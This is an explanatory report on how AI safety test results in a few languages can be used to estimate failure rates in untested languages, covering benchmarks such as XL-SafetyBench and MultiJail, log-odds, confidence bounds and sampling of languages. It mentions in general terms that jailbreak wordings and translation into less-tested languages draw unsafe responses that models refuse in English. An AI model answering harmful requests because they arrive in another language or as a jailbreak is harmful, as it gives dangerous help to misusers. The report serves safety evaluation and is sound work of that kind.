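# Statistical inference from tested to untested languages in AI safety evaluation

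## How safety is tested across languages, and what is left untested

Statistical inference from tested to untested languages means using an AI model's safety test results in some languages to estimate how safely it behaves in languages where nobody has tested it. The models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions or carry out requests in writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, but most of this training and the testing that follows is in English. People use the models in many other languages, and a model that converses well in Swahili or Telugu may still answer requests in those languages that it would refuse in English.

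Testing a model's safety in a few languages to judge its safety in others poses a problem similar to opinion polling, where a pollster questions a thousand people and draws conclusions about millions. Safety evaluations sample languages instead of people, and the sample is far smaller, usually ten or twenty. Evaluators don't choose the languages at random, and some are closely related, as Spanish and French are.

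### From prompts to a failure rate

A safety test begins with a set of prompts, the written requests that the tester will give the model. Some are direct requests for harmful help, and others are jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals.

The tester then needs the set in every language tested. Translating an English set is cheaper than having native speakers write the items. MultiJail, a benchmark (a published test set with a fixed way of scoring), consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. For BengaliMoralBench, thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), the source of both examples, reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. Native speakers wrote all of the items in eight of the 37, and two consist entirely of translations;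 most of the rest combine methods. A translated set puts the same questions in every language, so a gap between two languages has something to do with the language, or at least with the translation. Locally written items are closer to what people in a place would really ask, but the questions then differ between languages, and one set may simply be harder.

The model answers each prompt, often only once, and a judge uses written criteria to label the answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person who reads the language, but is often another language model because a test quickly produces thousands of answers. Both kinds of judge make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

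Evaluators count the labels to get the failure rate, which is the share of a defined set of test prompts, in one language, to which a model gives an unsafe response. The rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Mustafa and Wu cite a case in which ChatGPT failed on 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on local values, but on only 1.6% and 3.1% in two other Chinese-language sets with simpler prompts. This gap is wider than most tests find between languages.

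Testers also have to decide how to score nonsensical answers, which are more common in languages with little training text. If these answers count as safe because they help nobody, a model that handles a language poorly can have a low failure rate in that language.

### The institutes' joint exercise

Governments have tried this procedure together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili (Swahili), Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, violent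 crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from three existing sets, using both machine and human translation, and had native speakers check the results. Singapore's institute ran the tests. A language model judged the answers first, then human annotators judged them again, and the human label was used where the two disagreed.

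On average across the languages, annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the report does not identify which model received which score. The remaining 14.9% and 26.3% are only approximately failure rates in the sense used here, because an acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe and some of the prompts were harmless. Other languages generally scored slightly lower than English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15% below it. Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of written material, lagged behind English, as did languages with little.

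The averages hide large differences between categories and between models. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the two models gave acceptable responses to only about half of those prompts. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. On privacy, English, which usually scored highest, was about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other. The assumption that English is the safest language, which a tester might use to estimate safety in an untested one, therefore fails in one of the five categories.

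The model judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9%, in Japanese. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, which is appropriate because each language was tested in a single run, few annotators checked each other's work, and some languages had only part of the prompts. The Canadian institute translated 148 prompts into Cantonese, none of them from the jailbreaking set, so a Cantonese total would leave out the category in which the models did worst.

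### How much is left untested

The two standard catalogues of the world's languages are Ethnologue and Glottolog. Ethnologue's 29th edition lists 7,170 living languages. Glottolog also includes extinct languages, and its *About Languoids* gave a count of 7,674 spoken first languages in March 2026. Glottolog sorts these into 246 language families (groups of languages descended from a common ancestor) and 183 isolates (languages with no known relative).

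Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. That is 0.14% to 0.28% of living languages, though a much larger share of speakers, since testers tend to start with widely spoken languages. Among the works that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, one covers 28 languages and another, on toxic speech, covers 30. A benchmark of 64 African languages measures general ability, not safety. The 27 safety benchmarks largely omit the languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and those of much of sub-Saharan Africa, and only 7 focus mainly on languages with scarce digital text.

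Developers report testing their own models on a similar scale. The system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, covers seven languages in its test of single requests, with minimal differences between them, according to an online summary of the card's appendix, *Section 8*. Not long before, any reporting on multilingual safety was rare. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Of these, 20 offered wide language support, but only 5 came with an account of safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Research also concentrates on English. In the conference and workshop papers surveyed, work on English alone outnumbered all other safety work by 118 papers to 35 in 2024, and about half of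 the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

More testing will narrow the gap but not close it. The Frontier Model Forum assumes that no programme can fully cover 7,000 languages, and suggests tiers, with thorough tests for some languages, basic tests for others and a minimum safety floor for the rest. Evaluators will have to infer whether a model meets that floor in languages nobody has tested.

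### Ten languages to calculate with

The calculations use a single data set, from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten frontier models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama, in ten country-language pairs. The benchmark covers 50 kinds of harm for each country, 25 common to all ten countries and 25 specific to that country, with three requests for each kind in the local language. It rewords each of the 150 requests as a jailbreak in three ways, which makes 450 prompts per country. Language models did most of the drafting, and two native speakers per country chose among the drafts.

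Choi and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response, which is a failure rate as this report uses the term. They count partial or indirect help as unsafe. They count incoherent replies as safe but also tally them separately, and the ten frontier models gave almost none. The table gives the mean attack success rate over the ten models for each language. The language families follow the usual classification, and the last column is calculated from the rates.

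| Language (country) | Family | Mean failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | Indo-European | 34.5% | −0.64 |
| Indonesian (Indonesia) | Austronesian | 38.7% | −0.46 |
| Turkish (Türkiye) | Turkic | 39.1% | −0.44 |
| Hindi (India) | Indo-European | 42.2% | −0.31 |
| French (France) | Indo-European | 43.6% | −0.26 |
| German (Germany) | Indo-European | 43.9% | −0.25 |
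| Japanese (Japan) | Japonic | 47.9% | −0.08 |
| Spanish (Spain) | Indo-European | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| Korean (South Korea) | Koreanic | 52.8% | 0.11 |
| Arabic (UAE) | Afro-Asiatic | 57.0% | 0.28 |

The mean of the ten rates is 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The rates are this high partly because Choi and colleagues kept wordings that had already worked against three other models. The 57.0% rate for Arabic is therefore not the chance that an ordinary request in Arabic goes wrong.

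Choi and colleagues also warn that, with one country per language, the design cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country. The Arabic figure comes from prompts about life, law and institutions in the United Arab Emirates, and prompts about Egypt or Morocco might have produced a different figure. They propose comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which would begin to separate the two effects.

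Averaging over models is a further simplification, used here only for illustration. The averages for individual models range from 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral-Large-3, and the worst language differs between models. Seven of the ten models fail most often in Arabic, but Llama-4-Maverick fails least often in Arabic, at 68.7%, compared with 90% or more in every other language. A real safety claim would concern one model and use that model's ten rates.

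### Odds and log-odds

A gap in percentage points between two languages cannot be the same for every model, because percentages stop at 0 and 100. In the table, a middling model's failure rate is 22.5 points higher in Arabic than in English, but adding 22.5 points to an English failure rate of 90% would give 112.5%. Statisticians therefore often work with odds. For a failure rate p, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of unsafe responses for each safe one. A failure rate of 20% means one unsafe response for every four safe ones, so the odds are 0.25.

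The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 0.25 = −1.39. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower rates have negative log-odds, and higher rates have positive log-odds, without limit in either direction. Any sum or difference on this scale converts back into a rate between 0 and 100%. In the table, the log-odds rise by 0.92 from English to Arabic. If a model fails on 2% of English prompts, adding 0.92 to its log-odds gives a rate of 4.9%.

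A real model's rate may not change by that same step. Claude-4.6-Opus's rate rose from 4.0% in English to 21.1% in Arabic, a step of 1.86 in log-odds, which is twice as large. The log-odds scale keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%, but only data can show how far languages differ for a given model.

### Too few prompts and too few languages

The table's figures are uncertain for two reasons, the first of which is the limited number of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 45.3% of the 450 Korean prompts, and another 450 of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. If the prompts are independent of one another, the standard error (the typical size of such a chance difference) is the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. Here it is 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 40.7% to 49.9%. But the prompts are not quite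 independent, because they come in groups of three that word the same request differently. In the extreme case where the three wordings always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 150 prompts and the standard error is 4.1 points.

For safety, the upper end of the range matters most. It is usually stated as a confidence bound, a limit calculated by a method that puts it at or above the true failure rate in at least a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. Suppose a model gives no unsafe response to 100 prompts. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, but if the rate were 3%, the chance of 100 safe responses in a row would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. The tester can therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 3%. This bound applies only to prompts of that kind in the language tested.

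The second shortage is of languages, and adding more prompts does not fix it. Even if the ten rates in the table were exact, they would still range from 34.5% to 57.0%, and a tester who left out Arabic would have seen no rate above 52.8%.

For an average over languages the two shortages can be set side by side. Suppose, for the moment, that the tester drew k languages at random and put n independent prompts to the model in each. The squared standard error of the average is then

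τ²/k + v/(kn),

where τ is the between-language spread, the standard deviation of true failure rates across languages after removing noise from the finite number of prompts, and v is the average of p(1−p). The number of prompts appears only in the second term. If a single model had produced the ten rates in the table with 450 independent prompts in each language, τ would be about 6.4 points and the standard error of the average about 2.2 points. Ten times as many prompts, 4,500 per language, would bring it down only to 2.0. Ten more languages, with 450 prompts in each, would bring it down to 1.5.

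## Which failure rate is being inferred, and for which languages

A developer who tests a model in ten languages may claim that it is also safe in others. That claim could be about the average failure rate across the untested languages, the rate in one new language, the share of languages whose rate exceeds some limit, or the highest rate in any of them. Ten test results support these claims to very different degrees. For example, the standard error of 2.2 points calculated for the ten languages of XL-SafetyBench applies only to an average.

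### Four quantities in one invented population

Suppose people use a model in 100 languages. Its true failure rate is 2% in 80 of them, 10% in 15, 30% in four and 90% in one.

| Quantity | Value in the invented population |
|---|---|
| Average rate over the languages | 5.2% |
| Rate in one language drawn at random | 2% (80 chances in 100), 10% (15), 30% (4) or 90% (1) |
| Share of languages with a rate above 20% | 5% |
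| Highest rate in any language | 90% |

No language in this population has a rate near the average of 5.2%. Someone releasing the model in one new language, drawn at random, would do better with a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the next single value. The range from 2% to 10%, for example, contains the rates of 95 of the 100 languages. The share of languages above a threshold depends on where the developer sets it. Five languages have rates above 20%, and 20 have rates above 5%. For a tolerance bound, the developer instead chooses the share of languages and calculates a limit that, with stated confidence, at least that share stay below.

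The four quantities also respond differently to improvements. If the developer cut the failure rate in the worst language from 90% to 2%, the average would fall only from 5.2% to 4.3%, while the highest rate would fall from 90% to 30%.

The average also depends on how the languages are weighted. The 5.2% figure weights them equally. Suppose that 95% of the model's users speak the 80 safest languages, 4% speak the next 15, 0.9% speak the four with 30% failure rates, and 0.1% speak the worst. Weighted by users, the average is 2.7%. If all users send similar prompts, this figure better measures how often the model fails them as a whole, but the failure rate in the worst language hardly affects it because so few users speak it.

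For deliberate misuse, the highest failure rate matters most, because a person who wants harmful help can translate a request into whichever language works. Fairness is also an argument for looking at the worst case. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models are more accurate in some languages than in others, cites a 2021 proposal by Choudhury and Deshpande to choose between models by their score in their worst language instead of their average across languages. Under this rule, a model that scores 60% in every language would be chosen over one that scores 90% in most languages and 40% in one.

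Test reports often give the gap in failure rates between languages rather than the rates themselves. A small gap is compatible with any failure rate, since a model that fails on 60% of prompts in every language has no gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual measures of inequality between languages, which give a uniformly weak model and a uniformly strong one the same perfect score for equality. A finding of minimal differences between seven tested languages therefore can't be used to judge an eighth unless the report also gives the rates.

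### Why a random sample says so little about the worst language

If a tester draws ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages at random, the probability that they include the one with the highest failure rate is 10/7,000, or 0.14%. Testing 100 languages raises this to 1.4%, and a 50% chance would require testing 3,500.

Statistical analysis of the test results alone cannot rule out a much higher failure rate in an untested language. For example, model A might fail on 2% of prompts in each of 7,000 languages, while model B does the same in 6,999 of them but fails on every prompt in the last. Even if a tester measures the rate in each sampled language exactly, both models will show a 2% failure rate in every tested language in 99.86% of possible samples of ten.

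Suppose a procedure gives a valid 95% upper confidence bound on the highest rate, whatever the true rates are. For model B, the bound must be 100% in at least 95% of samples. Nearly all of those samples contain only rates of 2%, so the procedure must usually return 100% when all ten sampled rates are 2%. It will then return 100% for model A almost as often. A bound that is valid for every possible population is therefore nearly always 100%, which is useless.

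A tester can get a tighter upper bound only by adding an assumption, such as that the log-odds of failure follow a bell curve across languages, or that the model fails badly only in languages with some checkable feature. The sample gives little help in judging such an assumption, because it concerns the rare high-failure languages that the sample is likely to miss. A claim about the share of languages with failure rates above a limit needs much weaker assumptions, because a sample is unlikely to miss a large group of such languages.

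### Deciding which languages count

All four quantities depend on the target population, the set of languages the developer's claim covers, which need not include all 7,000 languages. A developer that offers a model only in the 24 official languages of the European Union can test all of them, which leaves no untested languages to make inferences about. If the budget covers only ten of the 24, a random sample of ten includes the language with the highest failure rate with probability 10/24, or 42%.

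A definition of the target languages is usable only if two people applying it to the same list would pick the same languages. "Languages that people use with the model" isn't usable unless the developer also states the minimum number of users and how it counts them. "Languages with at least a million speakers, according to Ethnologue" is better, although some cases remain hard to decide.

A model's failure rate can be low in a language it cannot understand, because its nonsensical answers are scored as safe. Suppose a model understands 10% of the prompts in a language and gives an unsafe response to half of those. Its failure rate is 5%. If a later version understands 90% of the prompts and still fails on half of those, the rate rises to 45%, although the model is no more likely to respond unsafely to a prompt it understands. Including many languages that a model barely understands in the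 target population therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

The developer can deal with this by limiting the claim to languages in which the model meets a set condition, such as giving relevant answers to at least 80% of harmless prompts. Testers can roughly check comprehension in far more languages than most safety benchmarks cover. For example, they could ask the model to translate sentences from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in 200 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues used it to measure how similarly a model represents English and other languages. The claim must then name the version of the model, because the next version may meet the condition in languages where this one does not.

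Which languages are untested depends on whether dialects count as separate languages. The international standard for language codes treats Arabic as a group of roughly thirty individual languages, while most safety benchmarks have a single column for it. If Arabic is one language, a test in the United Arab Emirates covers it, and Moroccan Arabic is not among the untested languages. If it is thirty, nearly all of them are untested, and Arabic has about thirty times the weight in an average that counts each language once. Either choice can be defended, but a developer must apply the same one to tested and untested languages. If a test in one variety covers all of Arabic, closely related varieties elsewhere cannot count as separate languages.

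People also write many languages in more than one script. Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, and a model that refuses a request in one script may not refuse it in the other. The accuracy benchmarks in *DEPART* already include a separate set of exam questions in ten Indian languages written in Latin letters. For safety too, it makes sense to define each member of the target population as a language in a particular script, so that Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters have separate failure rates.

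Language catalogues don't cover text that mixes languages, such as a sentence that begins in Hindi and ends in English. Ethnologue's 7,170 languages form about 25.7 million pairs, and writers can mix each pair in any proportion. The practical choice is to treat mixing as a property of the prompts and add some mixed prompts to the set for each language that people mix with others. A developer who doesn't do this should say that the claim excludes mixed text.

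### A fixed list or a sample

When the target population includes untested languages, the tested ones have to represent the rest, and the margin of error has to reflect this. Psychologists faced the same problem with words, and Herbert Clark named it in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Clark uses "language" to mean words, sentences and other verbal material, as does *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a mathematics benchmark for language models.

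In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell the thought experiment that Clark took from the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task, such as spelling, with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws a few nouns and a few verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that people do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter draws other words and finds the opposite. Both could repeat their experiments with new participants and get the same results, because each would reuse the same words and some words are easier than others, but neither would have learned anything about nouns and verbs in general.

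Both experimenters treated words as a fixed effect, as if the choice of words did not affect the conclusion. To generalize to all nouns and verbs, they should have treated words as a random effect, as a sample from a larger population whose variation adds to the uncertainty.

The same error can occur when evaluating language models. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how often "mango" appeared. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points either way, but it assumes that only the order and number of the two words vary. Rewording the question raised the score to 76.2%. With the original question but the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", the score was 29.6%. The 4.4-point margin applied to GPT-4's accuracy with one question and one pair of words, and was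 of almost no use for judging its ability to count.

Clark's fallacy can also arise with the ten languages of XL-SafetyBench. The mean failure rate is 42.5% in the five Indo-European languages and 47.1% in the other five, a difference of 4.6 points. Suppose, as before, that a single model produced these rates with 450 independent prompts in each language. If the conclusion is only about these ten languages, the uncertainty comes from the prompts, and the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The difference is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

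If the conclusion is about Indo-European and other languages in general, the standard error must also include the variation among languages within each group. It is then 4.3 points, about as large as the difference between the groups. Another draw of five languages from each group could easily reverse the result. As with the average, more prompts would barely reduce the standard error.

Researchers who compare models across languages disagree on whether to treat language as fixed or random. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), a study of how well models inflect invented words, treated the test items and participants as random and the language as fixed. This suits its finding that English differed significantly from the other tested languages. But the title makes a claim about languages in general, and for that claim each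 language is only one case, however many items the models answer in it. Uppadhyay and colleagues instead treated their 63 languages as random and estimated that a language's accuracy typically lies about 8 or 9 points above or below the accuracy expected from the model and benchmark.

An evaluation can validly treat its tested languages as a fixed list if it draws conclusions only about those languages. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, points out that researchers seldom care about a word such as "chair" except as an example of a larger class. But people do care about particular languages, so a failure rate for Spanish is useful to Spanish speakers even if it supports no conclusion about Catalan.

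Researchers dispute how far to take Clark's argument. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends it to most of psychology. He argues that psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample but seldom treat their stimuli, tasks or research sites as one, although they mean to generalise over those too. As a result, he expects many false positives and broad verbal claims that the statistics do not support. Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç object in a reply, *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (2022), that nobody can define the universe of possible tasks and measures from which a study's own are supposedly sampled.

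That objection has some force against prompts, because no list of all harmful requests exists. It is weaker against languages, because Ethnologue and Glottolog list them and a tester can sample from the list at random. Dialects and text that mixes languages are harder to classify, but a developer can define how to treat them before sampling.

### From questions to languages

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its advice on testing AI. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published in February 2026 as NIST report AI 800-3, separates two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

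The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but their uncertainty differs. The estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and enough repeated tries remove this uncertainty. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on the choice of questions, and repeated tries don't reduce the uncertainty from that choice. Intervals for generalized accuracy are therefore wider. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

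How much the second source matters depends on the test. Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three benchmarks and used mixed-effects models to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. They answered each question fairly consistently on the first set, which had word problems about simple tables, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second set, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, answers to the same question varied more and accuracy varied less from question to question. An evaluator who wants to know the generalized accuracy on table problems would therefore learn more from new questions, since repeating the old ones would add little.

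Keller and colleagues define the two accuracies for questions; the extension to languages here is not theirs. The benchmark failure rate is the average over the tested languages, and the generalized failure rate is the average over the target population. For the ten languages of XL-SafetyBench, with the same simplifications as before, the estimate of both rates is 44.8%. The standard error for the benchmark failure rate is 0.7 points. The 2.2 points given earlier would apply to the generalized failure rate only if the ten languages had been drawn at random. A developer who reports the 0.7-point standard error with a claim about other languages overstates the precision threefold.

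One weakness of the analogy is that the world's languages already exist, and the untested ones may differ systematically from the tested ones. The writer of a benchmark, by contrast, can usually produce more questions of the same kind, so "similar questions" has a fairly clear meaning.

### Exchangeability

The assumption of exchangeability rules out such systematic differences. Languages are exchangeable if swapping the names attached to their failure rates would leave the probability of every outcome the same. An untested language is then as likely as a tested one to have any given rate. With ten tested languages, one untested language and no ties, the untested one has a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest failure rate.

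Treating languages as exchangeable requires that the tester know nothing in advance that marks the untested languages as likely to have higher or lower failure rates than the tested ones. The rates need not be similar or independent.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in 40 languages, with the same amount of training data in each, but can test only ten. Choosing the ten at random guarantees that the tested and untested languages are exchangeable, even if failure rates differ widely across the 40. Choosing the first ten alphabetically doesn't guarantee exchangeability, but it would still be plausible, because a language's English name has little to do with how well the model handles it.

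The inference fails if the developer tests the ten languages with the most digital text and makes a claim about languages with very little. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks of understanding and reasoning covering 63 languages, and sorted the languages into five tiers by how much material exists in them. The average score rose from 0.42 in the lowest tier to 0.70 in the highest, and the differences between all pairs of tiers were statistically significant. A language's tier therefore helps predict how well a model will do in it.

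Those scores measure accuracy, and failure rates may not follow the same pattern. Arabic has far more digital text than most languages, yet it has the highest failure rate of the ten languages in XL-SafetyBench. In a language with very little text, poor comprehension could even lower the failure rate. If comprehension affects the failure rate and differs between the tested and untested languages, the tester has reason to doubt exchangeability, even without knowing which group has the higher failure rate.

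It may then be reasonable to make the weaker assumption that languages are exchangeable once the tester has accounted for their known features. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that features such as script, family, distance from English and the amount of available text explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning. Accounting for these features would shrink a language's typical deviation from 7.8 points to about 3.6 on understanding and from 8.8 to about 2.5 on reasoning, and only the remaining deviations would have to be exchangeable. A safety tester would have to estimate how much of the variance in failure rates the features explain, and ten languages are too few to separate the effects of that many features.

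## What a few languages can show if they were drawn at random

The limits calculated here depend on the tested and untested languages being exchangeable, which random sampling ensures. Existing benchmarks choose their languages in other ways, so for them these limits are a best case, and even then only modest conclusions are possible from ten languages.

### No failures in one language

The earlier bound of about 3% for 100 prompts without a failure is one case of a general formula. If a model gives safe responses to all of n independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that language is

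p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 75 prompts without a failure, the bound is 3.9%, and for 315, the size of MultiJail, it is 0.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answers. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The formula accounts only for failures that the judge detects. If the judge recognises 80% of unsafe responses, detecting no failures on 75 prompts gives an upper bound of 4.9% instead of 3.9%.

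*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows why a tester can't apply such a bound to other languages. Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A translation model produced the five non-English versions, and another small language model labelled the responses. The reported results leave out the 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

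On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe responses in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 in 375 (9.3%), ranging from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. A tester who had stopped after English would have reported an upper bound of 3.9%, which is below the measured rate in each of the other five languages. The true Tagalog rate could still be below 3.9%, since its 95% range is 2.9% to 14.7%, but the ranges for the other four languages lie entirely above 3.9%. The rates also depend on the mix of prompts, since 24 of the 35 failures came from the 25 "contextual" prompts, in which background text accompanies the request.

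Gaikwad calculates that a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.0013 if English and the other languages had the same failure rate. The calculation assumes that the 375 responses are independent, although the same 75 requests recur in all five languages. It also treats the six languages as fixed rather than randomly drawn. If they were exchangeable, English would have the lowest failure rate one time in six. The test is therefore good evidence that this model is safer in English than in these five languages taken together, but weak evidence about how English compares with other languages in general.

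The labels are another weakness because no speaker of the languages checked them. A judge that wrongly flagged one in eleven safe responses outside English would have produced about 35 failures by itself. Gaikwad partly checked the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, which changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points. The experiment also covers only one model. Gaikwad fairly calls it an existence proof, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a clean result in English need not carry over to other languages.

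### The share of languages above a threshold

To say something about untested languages, the tester has to count languages as well as prompts. Suppose that a share q of the target languages have failure rates above some threshold. A tester who draws k languages at random misses all of them with probability (1−q)^k. If every tested language is below the threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share is therefore

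q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

This is the same formula as for prompts, with languages in place of prompts. The bound is 25.9% for ten languages, and it takes 59 languages to bring it below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. For a single language the bound is 95%, so even if a tester had drawn English at random, a low rate in English would not rule out high rates in almost all other languages.

The tester doesn't have to fix the threshold in advance. Samuel Wilks, an American statistician, showed in 1941 that the highest value in a random sample can serve as the threshold, which is then called a tolerance bound. If exactly a share q of languages have failure rates above some value x, the highest tested rate is below x only if all k tested rates are, and the probability of that is again (1−q)^k.

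Arabic has the highest mean failure rate of the ten languages in XL-SafetyBench, at 57.0%. If Choi and colleagues had drawn the languages at random, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 25.9% of languages have a higher rate. That could still be more than 1,800 of the 7,170 living languages listed by Ethnologue, with no limit on how high their rates could be. But Choi and colleagues chose the ten for cultural diversity, variety of scripts and active local development of language models. Half of the ten also belong to one family, so they provide less information than ten independent draws would.

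The 25.9% depends only on the number of languages tested, so a safer model gets a lower threshold but the same share. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's highest rate in the ten languages was 9.1%, so the claim for it would be that at most 25.9% of languages have a rate above 9.1%. These claims are about the rates that the same test would measure in other languages.

The chance that one new language has a higher rate than all ten tested languages is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, as given earlier, and ties can only lower it. This chance is also the share of languages above the highest tested rate, averaged over many samples of ten. The share varies between samples but is below 25.9% in 95% of them.

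A developer usually releases a model in more than one new language. The probability that at least one of m new languages exceeds all k tested ones is m/(k+m). With ten tested languages, this probability is 50% for ten new languages and 90% for 90.

If some tested languages are above the threshold, the bound is the share of languages above it at which a random sample would include that many or fewer with a probability of 5%. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a failure rate of 50%. Two of the ten tested languages, Korean and Arabic, are above it, so the bound rises to 50.7%. If only one were above it, the bound would be 39.4%.

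The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the share of languages with high rates. In Gaikwad's test, the lowest rate among the five languages other than English was 6.7%. If those five were a random sample of all non-English languages, at least 55% of non-English languages would have a measured rate of 6.7% or more.

When the list of languages is short, the formula for a very large population sets too high a limit on how many could be above a threshold, because each language tested leaves fewer untested. Suppose a developer tests ten of the European Union's 24 official languages, drawn at random, and finds all ten below the threshold. If five of the 24 were above it, a sample of ten would miss all five with probability 4.7%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most four are above it, whereas the formula would give a limit of six.

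### When the prompts may miss a failure

These bounds assume the tester knows whether each tested language's failure rate is above or below the threshold. But a model that fails on 1% of prompts in a language has a 47% chance of showing no failures in 75 prompts. So when no tested language shows a failure, the bound has to allow both for high-failure languages that weren't sampled and for sampled ones where the prompts happened to produce no failures.

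Let q be the share of languages with a failure rate above t, and suppose that the tester sees no failure in n prompts in each of k random languages. A randomly drawn language has a rate above t with probability q, and it then shows no failure with probability at most (1−t)^n. A language with a lower rate shows none with probability at most 1. So the probability that a random language shows no failure is at most

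1 − q + q(1−t)^n.

The probability that all k show none is at most the k-th power of this expression. Setting that to 5% and solving for q gives the upper bound

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) / (1 − (1−t)^n).

The numerator is the earlier bound for k languages. The denominator is the probability that n prompts reveal at least one failure in a language whose failure rate is exactly t. For a threshold of t = 1%, the bounds are as follows.

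| Languages, all without a failure | 75 prompts each | 315 prompts each | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.9% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 9.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With ten languages, going from 75 to 315 prompts per language nearly halves the bound, but adding more prompts after that, however many, would lower it by only about one more percentage point. Once each language has about 3/t prompts, or 300 for a threshold t of 1%, only adding languages lowers the bound noticeably.

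Testing more languages is often better well before that point. Testing 10 languages with 315 prompts each requires 3,150 responses and gives a bound of 27%. Spreading the same number of responses over 42 languages, with 75 prompts each, lowers the bound to 13%. If the cost depended only on the number of responses, it would always be better to test more languages with fewer prompts in each, down to a single prompt per language.

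Each added language requires paying for translators, native speakers who check the prompts, and judges. If adding a language costs as much as running 100 prompts, the cheapest way to reach a given bound for a threshold of 1% is to use about 115 prompts per language and spend the rest of the budget on more languages. If it costs as much as running 500 prompts, the best number rises to about 210 per language. On either assumption, a developer who already has 315 prompts per language should spend any further money on adding languages.

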